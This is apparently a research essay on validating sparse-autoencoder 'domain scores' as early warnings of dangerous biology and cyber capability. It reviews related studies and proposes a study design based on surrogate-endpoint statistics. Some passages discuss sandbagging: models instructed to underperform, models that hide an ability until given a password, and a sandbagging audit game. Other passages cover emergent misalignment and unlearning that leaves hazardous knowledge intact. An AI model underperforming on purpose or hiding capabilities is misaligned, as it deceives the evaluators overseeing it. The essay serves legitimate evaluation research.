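A web search in December 2026 found no studies that compare SAE features with dangerous-capability test results across models in biology or cybersecurity. This single search may have missed work that uses other terms.

The unlearning experiments described earlier use a suitable criterion, accuracy on WMDP, but they change features inside one model at a time. The pilot audit of biology refusals compares features with what a model was willing to answer. A few other studies have designs closer to a direct test, but they predict something other than dangerous capability.

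### Hazard-related words behind a refusal

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether two models that refuse harmful requests equally often can still differ internally. They made two versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One version received only safety training, while the other was trained on examples of harmful compliance before receiving the same safety training. They repeated this three times at each size, producing nine pairs of models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, both types of model complied less than 0.5% of the time on average.

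The internal measure does not use an SAE. It translates a model's activations into words with a Jacobian lens, a matrix *J* that estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the final layer. The model's own output step then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\text{token scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell),$$

where *h* is the activation vector at layer ℓ and *W* with subscript *U* is the model's output table. The lens keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model, which sees only the request and one token at a time, judges whether the token is concretely relevant and whether it names a harmful goal or a means of reaching it. Words that merely recognise a hazard or express caution don't count. The final measure is the average number of dangerous words per list of 20, taken at four points in the answer and over layers between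 45% and 90% of the way through the model.

This separates hazard recognition from harmful content, which a sum of topic features can't do. Human annotators checked 110 words that the judge had rated as concrete hazards and agreed with the rating for 107. They did not check whether the judge had correctly classified words as goals or means, so that classification depends on the judge alone.

The team ran 800 requests in eight domains, including cyber abuse, fraud and self-harm. No domain is devoted to biology or chemistry. The team then gave both versions of each model the same further training on harmful examples and measured how much their compliance rose. In the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, 200 examples raised compliance from zero to 44.8% in the previously exposed version and from 0.2% to 32.9% in the other, a gap of about 12 percentage points.

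| Model size | Internal gap, all domains | Internal gap, cyber abuse | Compliance gap after 200 examples | Compliance gap after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.072 | 0.101 | 6.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 4 billion | 0.106 | 0.183 | 12.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 7 billion | 0.066 | −0.066 | 4.1 points | 5.7 points |

An internal gap of 0.1 means one extra dangerous word in every ten 20-word lists. The overall gaps are therefore small, but they are positive at all three sizes.

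After 200 examples, the three model sizes fall in the same order by compliance gap as by internal gap. With only three sizes, that would happen by chance one time in six, and after 1,000 examples the order is reversed. The 7-billion-parameter result is also noisy. Compliance after 200 examples had a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points between runs, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

The cyber result is the most relevant to a domain score, and it changes sign at the largest size. It probably also changes sign between training runs. In the one 7-billion-parameter run that Yang and colleagues used to check their method, all eight domains had positive gaps, so the negative average for cyber abuse must come from the other two runs. A developer who trained a single pair of models could have found either a positive or a negative gap.

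The same checks show how much the result depends on the readout. The table gives the overall internal gap in one run per size, with the same activations and answers for each readout.

| Readout | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lens for each version | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| One lens from the original model, used for both | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| No lens, activations go straight to the output step | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

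At 4 billion parameters, the largest gap among the three readouts is almost six times the smallest. The readout also changes how the model sizes rank. The 7-billion-parameter model has the smallest gap with separate lenses, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model has the smallest with either of the other two readouts. Refitting the lens on different ordinary text made almost no difference, so the type of readout matters much more than the text used to fit it. SAE scores similarly depend on which dictionary is used.

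Each version also writes its own refusal, so the word lists could differ just because one version tends to name the crime it is refusing to help with.

Yang and colleagues describe a regression that comes close to the test needed for a domain score. For each domain in each pair of models, it predicts the later compliance gap from the earlier internal gap, adjusting for model size and domain. It has 72 observations from nine runs, and the compliance results come from 400 requests not used in the internal measurement. However, the paper reports no coefficient, so it is unknown whether a larger internal gap in a domain such as cyber abuse was followed by more compliance in that domain.

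Even a strong coefficient would reflect willingness more than capability. HarmBench's grader checks whether a model went along with a request, so a useless phishing guide can count as much as an effective one. The two versions in each pair also began as the same model, and they probably differ far less in capability than in willingness. *DANGERLENS* does support one reason for wanting an internal score, which is that models that behave almost identically can differ internally.

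SAE features have also predicted willingness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models that become broadly malicious after narrow training, such as training on insecure code. It compares SAE features before and after the training and identifies a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This feature can be used to predict whether a model will show this kind of misalignment. Testing the warning claim requires much the same design, with a test of dangerous capability in place of the test for malicious answers.

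Some evidence suggests that such features also correspond between models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that the same kinds of feature shifted in four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. The researchers sorted the features by hand, using each feature's label. A catalogue of feature types might therefore transfer between models even when individual features do not match, though nobody seems to have tried this with biology or hacking.

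### Forecasting what training will change

Training a model on one subject often lowers its accuracy in others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to forecast, before training, how much accuracy in each subject will change. Their SAE-based Transferability Score predicts performance rather than willingness, and one version of it is almost a domain activation score.

The first step is to guess which features the training will shift. The team puts worked answers from the training data into the prompt and records which features change most compared with the question alone. If *f* is a feature's activity, the catalogue *D* contains the 100 features with the largest average value of

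$$\big(f_j(\text{worked answers}, x) - f_j(x)\big)^2$$

over training questions *x*. For a set of mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 7B, 57 of these 100 features were also among the 100 that shifted most in the actual training.

The second step scores every other subject on those features. The simpler version adds up their activity on questions *q* from the subject:

$$\text{STS}_{\text{activity}} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_{j \in D} f_j(q).$$

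The other version measures how much the same features change when the prompt includes worked answers from that subject.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 817 mathematics problems and tested them before and after training on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with 14 subjects. They correlated each version of the score with the size of the change in accuracy.

| Version of the score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
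|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Change with worked answers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The correlations are probably a little too high, because the team calculated them only on the subjects whose accuracy had changed most and least, and leaving out the middle strengthens a correlation. If they kept the four largest and four smallest changes for Qwen, a correlation of 0.70 over all 14 subjects would become about 0.78. The method also worked on Qwen with two other training sets, on coding (correlation 0.77) and men's mental health (0.71).

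The predictions were much better when the team first identified the features likely to shift. Without that step, predicting Qwen's changes from SAE activity gave a correlation of only 0.08, and using raw activations gave 0.03. This suggests that a domain score is more likely to predict behaviour if it is built from features with a known connection to the outcome than if it adds up everything active on a subject.

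Each correlation compares subjects within a single model, so differences in general capability between models can't explain it, but it also provides no evidence that the score can rank models. A simpler explanation is that mathematics training mostly affects subjects that involve calculation, such as engineering and physics. Overall similarity between a subject's activations and those for the training data correlated at only 0.11 with the changes, which counts against this explanation. A direct measure of how mathematical each subject is would have been a better check.

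A safety warning also needs to indicate whether a capability will rise or fall, but the Transferability Score predicts only the size of the change. That was good enough here because accuracy fell in nearly every subject. However, Qwen gained 1.5 points in biology while losing 9.8 in engineering, and the score would not have distinguished the gain from a loss.

The forecasts were also poor for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of worked answers, because the first step identified fewer of the features that actually shifted. When the team used the shifted features taken from the trained model, the correlation became strong again. This limitation matters less for the warning claim, because a developer checking a new version already has both models and can measure which features shifted.

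### Do stronger models use fewer neurons?

Some researchers have compared an internal number with benchmark results across a panel of models. Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, propose the Model Utilization Index, the share of a model's neurons that it uses on a set of tasks. For each token the model writes, they calculate how strongly each neuron pushed the model towards that token, and in each layer they keep the top 0.1% of neurons. The index counts every neuron that makes the list at least once:

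$$\text{MUI} = \frac{\text{number of different neurons used on the tasks}}{\text{number of neurons in the model}}.$$

They report a similar trend when they count SAE features instead of neurons. Most of their models have about 7 billion parameters.

Better models used fewer neurons. Across six benchmarks, the fitted curve was

$$\text{MUI} = 26.0 - 3.53 \ln(P),$$

where both MUI and accuracy *P* are percentages. A model that answers 25% of questions correctly would use about 14.7% of its neurons, and one that answers 80% correctly would use about 10.6%. If the same is true of biology features, a domain score that counts active features could fall as a model becomes more capable.

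Cao and colleagues also tested whether the index helps to rank models. They ranked nine models by accuracy divided by the square root of MUI, then compared this ranking with a reference ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.894, compared with 0.864 for accuracy alone. But they had arranged the reference ranking by hand, guided by their own plot of accuracy against MUI, so the index had already influenced the ranking it was tested against. The combined measure did better than accuracy alone on three benchmarks, worse on the two coding benchmarks and the same on the sixth.

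The direction of the relationship is also unreliable. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code used more neurons both on a coding test, where it improved, and on a mathematics test, where it got worse.

Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, applied MUI to 13 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Within a family, newer models were generally more accurate and used fewer neurons, which means a lower MUI. Across all 13 models, which come from different developers, their published figures instead show a positive rank correlation between accuracy and MUI on all seven benchmarks, from about 0.2 on MMLU to about 0.7 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

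The direction of the link can even change while one model is training. Ying and colleagues followed ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model. On a test of school science questions, accuracy rose from 25.7% to 60.5% over the whole period, while MUI rose from 10.8% to 17.3% in the first third of training and then drifted down to 15.2%. On one coding test, MUI rose for most of training and was highest at the end. Someone therefore couldn't tell from a change in MUI alone whether the model was getting better or worse.

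As with the Jacobian lens, the results depend on how the index is defined. The main definition ranks neurons by their contribution to the output. By that measure, GPT-OSS 20B used 1.6% of its neurons on grade-school mathematics problems, and a small DeepSeek-V2 model used 4.8%. Ranking neurons by raw activation instead reversed the order, with GPT-OSS at 4.7% and the DeepSeek model at 3.4%. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a direct, quantitative link between the index and performance "remains challenging" to establish.

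Neuron counts may be more useful for judging individual answers from one model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, sampled 64 answers to each problem in a mathematics competition and found that the model activated far fewer neurons when it answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly, it tended to switch strategy repeatedly, which activated more neurons. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, choosing the answer with the fewest neurons raised accuracy on competition problems from 74.6% to 85.0%, close to the 86.7% from a majority vote. The same rule lowered accuracy on three coding benchmarks.

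Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in neuron use between right and wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The results may disagree because the competition answers contain long reasoning, which leaves much more room for false starts.

Other internal measures may also track general capability. *Diff-eRank* (Wei et al., 2024) measures how much redundant information a model has learned to remove from its activations. This measure increases with model size and correlates well with accuracy, so it would probably correlate with WMDP results too. A direct test of a domain score could include a measure like this as a rival predictor. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, among eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, some with similar benchmark scores had quite different internal profiles. Internal measures can therefore contain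 information that accuracy leaves out, but researchers would still need to show that these differences predict dangerous capability.

### The closest studies compared

The table shows how closely each of the main studies matches a direct test. None of them uses a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, an agentic cyber task or an uplift study as its criterion. The two studies that compare the most models, by Cao and colleagues and by Ying and colleagues, use general benchmarks as their criterion, so they have no separate control for general capability.

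| Study | Internal measure | Criterion | Models | Control for general capability | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Dangerous words read from activations | Compliance with harmful requests after further training | 18 versions of three Qwen1.5 models | Partial, through paired versions of the same model | Described, but no coefficient reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 SAE features likely to shift in training | Size of the change in accuracy, by subject | 3 | Yes, through comparisons within one model | Partial, with two more training sets on one model |
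| Cao and colleagues | Share of neurons or SAE features used | General benchmarks and a hand-made ranking | 9 in the ranking test | No | No |
| Ying and colleagues | Share of neurons used | General benchmarks | 13, plus 10 checkpoints of one model | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of neurons used in one answer | Whether the answer is correct | 3 | Yes, through comparisons within one model | Partial, with further benchmarks |

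## What would a convincing validation study need?

A direct test could reasonably start with about 40 models and SAEs from a single training recipe. A correlation across those models would not be enough to validate the scores, because a measure can predict an outcome well and still fail as a substitute for it.

### Why a correlate can fail as a substitute

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they use in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. Like domain scores, surrogates are appealing because they are usually quicker and cheaper to measure.

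In the classic failure of a surrogate endpoint, irregular heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with drugs did not prevent it. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with these extra beats had almost four times the usual risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed the beats, and US regulators approved them for severe cases. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. A trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo in people who had survived heart attacks. There were 63 deaths among the 755 people on the drugs and 26 among the 743 on the placebo (group sizes from the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*).

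Fleming and DeMets list several causes of such failures, and all of them could affect domain scores. The surrogate may lie outside the causal path to the outcome. If biology features respond only to the topic, for instance, safety training that suppresses them would lower the score without reducing the danger. A change may also affect the outcome without affecting the surrogate. For example, practice with tools could make a model better at hacking without teaching it any security facts. Finally, a change may have unintended effects. A new version might know slightly less virology but understand novices' vague questions much better, and so help them more.

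The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate *S* has to capture the whole relationship between the treatment *Z* and the true outcome *Y*:

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S).$$

In other words, once researchers know *S*, they learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing the treatment. For a domain score, the treatment is whatever the developer changed between two versions of a model. To pass this test, two versions with the same cyber score would have to hack equally well, even if only one had been trained on long tasks with tools. A cyber score would almost certainly fail. The test is also hard for most medical surrogates to pass, and a checklist for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important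 but of limited use in practice.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, replaced this pass-or-fail test with two numbers. The individual-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome agree among patients, after allowing for treatment. The trial-level R² measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. If *a* and *b* are those two effects in each trial, the simple version is

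$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,b)^2}{\mathrm{var}(a)\,\mathrm{var}(b)}.$$

In advanced ovarian cancer, the time until the disease progressed was a good surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level. In macular degeneration, sight at six months was a poor surrogate for sight at one year, with corresponding values of 0.69 and 0.48.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the trial-level test to language-model products. Each "trial" is a change to the product, and the test is whether the change in an offline evaluation predicts the change in user behaviour. He proves that a measure can pass Prentice's test within every trial and still fail to predict which changes will help, and that the reverse is also possible. He treats agreement in ranking different models as a separate claim, so for domain scores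 his test is relevant to the warning claim, which needs pairs of versions.

Pairs of versions would also yield a surrogate threshold effect. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) defines this as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) presents it as a practical alternative to a fixed cut-off for R². For a domain score, it would be the smallest rise that reliably predicts a rise in dangerous capability. If no real upgrade raises the score that much, it can't be used as a warning.

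### The panel and the frozen score

The study should cover biology and cybersecurity, which have the best behavioural tests. Its main panel would be 40 open-weight chat models, two sizes from each of 20 families. Models in the same family tend to be similar, so 20 pairs are more informative than four families of ten. By the earlier formula, the 40 models are equivalent to about 27 independent ones if half the variation lies between families.

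Public SAEs can't supply this panel, so the team would have to train its own. He et al. show that Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope keep a fixed number of features active on each token, while the Gemma collections use a threshold, so the number varies. Gemma Scope 2 adds Matryoshka training, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models, but for six of them its SAEs were trained on the base version, while most behavioural tests use chat versions.

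These are the choices it could fix before running any behavioural test:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| SAE design | Matryoshka, with 16 features per entry of the activation vector and 100 active per token |
| SAE training text | One mixture of web pages, chats and textbooks for every model |
| Layers | One quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the model |
| Seeds | Three at each layer |
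| Catalogue | 100 features per domain in each SAE |
| Prompts | 500 short prompts per domain, plus 500 neutral ones |
| Aggregation | Mean over tokens and features, then over layers and seeds |
| Normalisation | Against neutral text, then against botany and contract law |
| Behavioural tests | Same checkpoint, tools and token budget, with safeguards off where possible |

Other choices would be defensible. Fixing them in advance matters more than getting each one right.

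The feature catalogue needs the most care. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that choosing features by their correlation with a task "suffers critically from multiple testing issues". The team should therefore use textbook passages to choose them, without looking at benchmark questions, models' benchmark results or the papers behind WMDP. For biology, it could compare passages about viruses and bacteria with similarly written ones about plants and food chemistry. It would use half of the passages to pick the features that best separate the two sets, and the other half to check them.

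The prompts should make the model supply knowledge that the text leaves out. A passage that explains how influenza copies itself would activate biology features in almost any model, but a prompt that names a viral enzyme and stops just before stating its function leaves more for a knowledgeable model to add. Harmless textbook facts are enough.

The team would then publish its code and analysis plan, along with a digital fingerprint of the catalogue and prompts so that others could detect any later edit. It could work out practical problems beforehand on Gemma 2, which has many public SAEs, and leave that family out of the panel.

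Before comparing the score with anything else, the team should check whether different seeds give similar scores. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features against validity criteria from several sciences, notes that low agreement between training runs limits how valid any result can be. If one model's score varies between seeds as much as scores vary between models, the study should stop there.

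### What the score has to beat

The study has to show that the score has incremental validity, meaning that it adds information beyond what evaluators already have. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) applies the same standard to AI agents, asking what a score for an agent's working process adds once evaluators know whether the agent finished and how much the run cost.

For a domain score, the main rival is general capability. The team would hold out one family at a time, fit its formulas on the other 19, and predict the behavioural results of the two models it held out. One formula uses only general capability *G*, and the other adds the domain score *S*. The gain is

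$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \left(Y_m - \hat Y_m^{\,G+S}\right)^2}{\sum_m \left(Y_m - \hat Y_m^{\,G}\right)^2}.$$

A gain of 0.2 means adding the domain score cuts the squared error by a fifth, and a negative gain means adding it makes the predictions worse. A reasonable target, set in advance, is a gain of at least 0.1 with a 95% interval entirely above zero. The team should calculate that interval by resampling whole families. The measure of general capability should contain no biology or security questions, or it will already include some of the information the domain score is supposed to add.

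A text-only topic classifier gives every model the same result on fixed prompts because it reads only the prompts. This makes it a fair baseline for flagging, but it can't rank models. To make it useful for ranking, the team could have each model complete the prompts and use the classifier to rate how much specialist content the answers contain. If those ratings predict dangerous capability as well as the domain score does, measuring activations is unnecessary.

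For a fair comparison with the SAE features, the team would train the linear probe on the same textbook passages, run it on the same prompts and normalise it in the same way.

Randomly chosen features are the last baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 20 random active features as one comparison for its text classifiers, and averages over five draws. A domain-score study could use 1,000 draws, because the SAE already computes every feature's activity. Each draw should match the catalogue in how often its features are active, and the real catalogue should predict better than at least 950 of the draws.

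The team should also repeat the analysis with partly random dictionaries. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, these dictionaries performed about as well as fully trained SAEs at classification, interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and changing a model's output (0.73 against 0.72). The domain score should predict behavioural test results clearly better with the trained dictionaries than with the partly random ones.

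### A biology score should predict biology

Psychologists expect good measures of the same ability to agree (convergent validity) and a good set of measures to distinguish between different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both criteria to language models.

AI benchmarks often fail the second requirement. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests or two knowledge tests did. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

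This study could confuse the effect of test format with the effect of domain, because most biology tests consist of questions and the best cyber tests are agentic. A score that tracked skill at answering questions would seem specific to biology. Each domain therefore needs both a question test and a practical one. The table gives the correlations that a valid score might show after adjustment for general capability. Nobody has measured these correlations, so they are targets for the study.

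| Score | Virology questions | Correcting lab protocols | Security questions | Agentic cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Cyber | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Contract law | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If both scores correlated with the two question tests but with neither practical test, the scores would probably be measuring general test-taking ability or factual recall. If every correlation was high before the adjustment and near zero after it, the scores would be measuring general capability.

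Desai and colleagues measure this by subtracting a test's average correlation with tests of the same trait from its average correlation with tests of a different trait. For a social bias benchmark compared with reasoning tests, the difference was 0.15, which suggests that the benchmark partly measures reasoning. The biology score in the table has an average correlation of 0.05 with the cyber tests and 0.40 with the biology tests, a difference of −0.35. The study should require this difference to be clearly below zero.

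The study should also drop any test on which models score too close together. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks because the gap between the best and median models was under 5% on their normalised scale.

### Models with known answers

Correlations across 40 models can't show what the score responds to, because those models differ in hundreds of ways. Researchers can learn more by comparing models that differ in one known way.

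| Model | What happens to its behaviour | What a valid score should do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without hazardous text | Hazardous knowledge is much lower, general knowledge about the same | Come out clearly lower than for the unfiltered version | No difference, so the score follows topic |
| Put through unlearning | Accuracy drops, but knowledge may remain | Fall only as far as the loss survives retraining | Falls as far as the first drop in accuracy |
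| Further trained on harmless biology | Hazardous accuracy hardly changes | Hardly change | Rises, so the score follows familiarity with the subject |
| Instructed to underperform | Accuracy drops, knowledge stays | Stay the same | Falls with the answers |

The team can't know how much the domain score should fall after unlearning until they have tried to restore the knowledge. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 30% after unlearning and returns to 55% after a little retraining. Most of the knowledge was still in the model, so the score should have fallen only slightly. If it fell as sharply as accuracy did, then the score, like the benchmark, failed to detect knowledge the model still had. This could easily happen with unlearning methods that scramble activations.

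The harmless training material needs checking too. A set of papers on vaccines might well teach a model facts that are useful for misuse, in which case the score should rise. The team should measure the model's accuracy on hazardous questions before and after the training, and check whether the score changed with it.

The underperformance test adds an instruction to the prompt, so the comparison prompt should contain an equally long instruction to do well. The score should cover only the tokens after the instruction. A harder version of the test would use models that hide an ability until they receive a password.

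Most of these comparisons don't need new SAEs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used one public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and two sandbagging models derived from it, and describes this as common practice for models that differ by a small amount of training. It left out the game's honest models because each came from a different original model and would have needed its own SAE. The team should confirm that the shared SAE reconstructs both models' activations about equally well, since a poorer fit alone could lower the score. Models trained from scratch without hazardous text need their own SAEs, trained with several seeds.

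### Removing the features

If a model uses the catalogued features to answer biology questions, removing them should lower its accuracy. The strength of a feature's association with a task is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had picked out and ranked 39 features associated with the task. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

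They chose that example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it. Across four models, they tried to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. Predictions from linear probes had the right sign in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the activations would alter the output. Computing the gradients takes one backward pass per prompt, so the team could use them as a quick first check on the whole catalogue.

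The main test should remove the whole catalogue at once, because features interact. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different subsets of 16 features and tried to predict the results. Adding up the features' separate effects worked well, but allowing for interactions between pairs gave better predictions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. In a steering test, including these interactions raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.59 to 0.78.

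The team would remove the features in the biology catalogue, then those in the cyber catalogue, then random features with similar activity, and run both domains' tests each time. Removing the biology features should hurt biology results more than cyber results, and removing the cyber features should do the opposite. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. According to Mechanistic Validity, researchers have not tested for it in the vast majority of SAE features.

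The intervention may well have no effect. In the unlearning experiments described earlier, setting biology features to zero was generally ineffective. In that case, the score could still predict danger, but only as a correlate outside the causal path, like the irregular heartbeats. A new training method could then break the correlation without warning, so developers would have to revalidate the score whenever they changed how they train models.

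### Many models first, then a few uplift trials

Fleming and DeMets accept surrogate endpoints in screening trials, which help researchers decide whether to test a treatment in a large definitive trial. A study could similarly use domain scores to decide whether to test a model's behaviour extensively.

The first stage would run the question tests, practical tests and domain scores on all 40 models. Testing the warning claim would also require about 50 pairs of successive versions or training checkpoints. In a simulation by Buyse and colleagues where the trials differed little from one another, their full statistical model could be fitted in 98% of runs with 50 trials but only 44% of runs with ten.

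Noise is a bigger problem for changes than for levels, because a change includes the errors from both versions. In an example from Schultzberg, a true R² of 0.6 between two sets of changes appears as 0.24 in the data. He corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error from the observed variances. The team could do the same if it repeated the behavioural tests and trained with several seeds.

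Only a score that passed the first stage would go on to uplift trials. This second stage could use two pairs of models. The models in each pair would have similar general capability but very different biology scores, so general capability alone would predict no difference in how much they help people. The trial would need 375 participants, with 75 using each model and 75 using only the internet. Comparing the 150 who used the high-scoring models with the 150 who used the low-scoring ones could detect a gap of about 16 percentage points in success rate.

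Because the most extreme scores are partly luck, the team should train SAEs with new seeds and confirm the gap before recruiting participants. Even then, four models are too few to establish a ranking, though testing them could show that the score is a bad one. If the high-scoring models helped people no more than the others did, developers would have little reason to use the score to decide which models need an uplift trial.

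### Missed models and false alarms

Developers would use the score to decide whether a model needs a full evaluation, so the study should judge the score by whether those decisions are right, rather than by its correlation with behavioural test results.

Suppose that ten of the 40 models turn out to be dangerous enough on the behavioural tests to need extra safeguards. The team sets each threshold on the other families, then counts errors on the family it held out. With invented results, and a missed dangerous model counting as much as ten false alarms, the comparison might look like this:

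| Basis for ordering a full evaluation | Dangerous models missed, of 10 | False alarms, of 30 | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| Domain score | 3 | 5 | 35 |
| Both together | 1 | 6 | 16 |

Here the domain score is worse than general capability when used alone but valuable in combination with it.

How much weight to give false alarms and missed detections depends on the use. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for their misuse monitor, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, which makes sense for a monitor that runs on every conversation. A developer screens new models only a few times a year, so missing a dangerous model is much worse than the modest expense of an unnecessary evaluation.

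With only ten dangerous models, the score's true miss rate could be as high as 26% even if it missed none of them.

The study should also test whether domain scores help a developer choose which models to evaluate when the budget is limited. If a developer can fully evaluate only eight of the 40 models, choosing at random will catch two of the ten dangerous ones on average. Choosing by domain score should catch more than that, and more than choosing by general capability. The comparison with chance matters because *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) warns that under a tight budget, decisions based on a surrogate can turn out worse than random ones.

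Schultzberg points out that once a score is in use, its link to safety could weaken without anyone noticing, because developers who stop testing low-scoring models no longer find out whether those models are safe. He proposes continuing to test a random share of the cases that the rule would have let through. For domain scores, developers could fully evaluate one in five low-scoring models. A rule also may not reduce testing at all. In Schultzberg's trial on 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, the link was so weak that the rule required a live test for every change.

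### Cost, closed models and sensitive data

Question benchmarks are relatively cheap to run. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips to collect their results, or roughly $3,150 at $3 an hour. Agentic tasks cost more because a single attempt can use millions of tokens.

Forty models, with three layers per model and three seeds per layer, require 360 SAEs. One pass of the training text through a model can supply the activations for all nine of its SAEs, which saves a lot of computation, but training the SAEs would probably still be the largest computing expense. The uplift trials would probably cost more than the rest of the study combined. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. Planning tasks on a computer are cheaper to run, but this study would need more than twice as many participants.

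Closed models need a different arrangement, since only their developers can read the activations. A developer could train SAEs using the published recipe, run the frozen code and send its scores to an independent body such as AISI. That body would run the behavioural tests and withhold the results until it had the scores, so that neither side could adjust its numbers to fit the other's.

Much of the material is safe to publish, including the textbook prompts, the code and the summary results. A list of the features that respond most to hazardous biology might help someone strengthen those features, so the team could publish the selection rule and share the list only with vetted researchers. It could restrict sensitive test questions and transcripts of uplift trials in the same way. The tasks in those trials should use harmless organisms, as Active Site's did. The tests with known answers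 add little risk, because they mostly use models that have less hazardous knowledge than the original or are instructed to hide it. Retraining an unlearned model restores hazardous knowledge, but only to about the original model's level.

### What a smaller team could do first

A small team could start with the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. Using one layer and three seeds per model, the team would need to train six SAEs instead of 360.

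The team would choose its catalogue from textbooks, freeze the prompts, and compute a biology score and a contract-law score for both models. The contract-law score should be the same in both. The biology score should be lower in the filtered model, by clearly more than it varies between seeds. It should also distinguish the two models better than random features and a linear probe do.

A second project could use Gemma 2 and its public SAEs to compare prompts that ask the model to do well with prompts that ask it to fail. This would require no SAE training. A team that later compares across models could take its measure of general capability from the results Desai and colleagues have released for all 53 models.

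If the filtered and unfiltered models get the same biology score, there is no good reason to train the other 354 SAEs.
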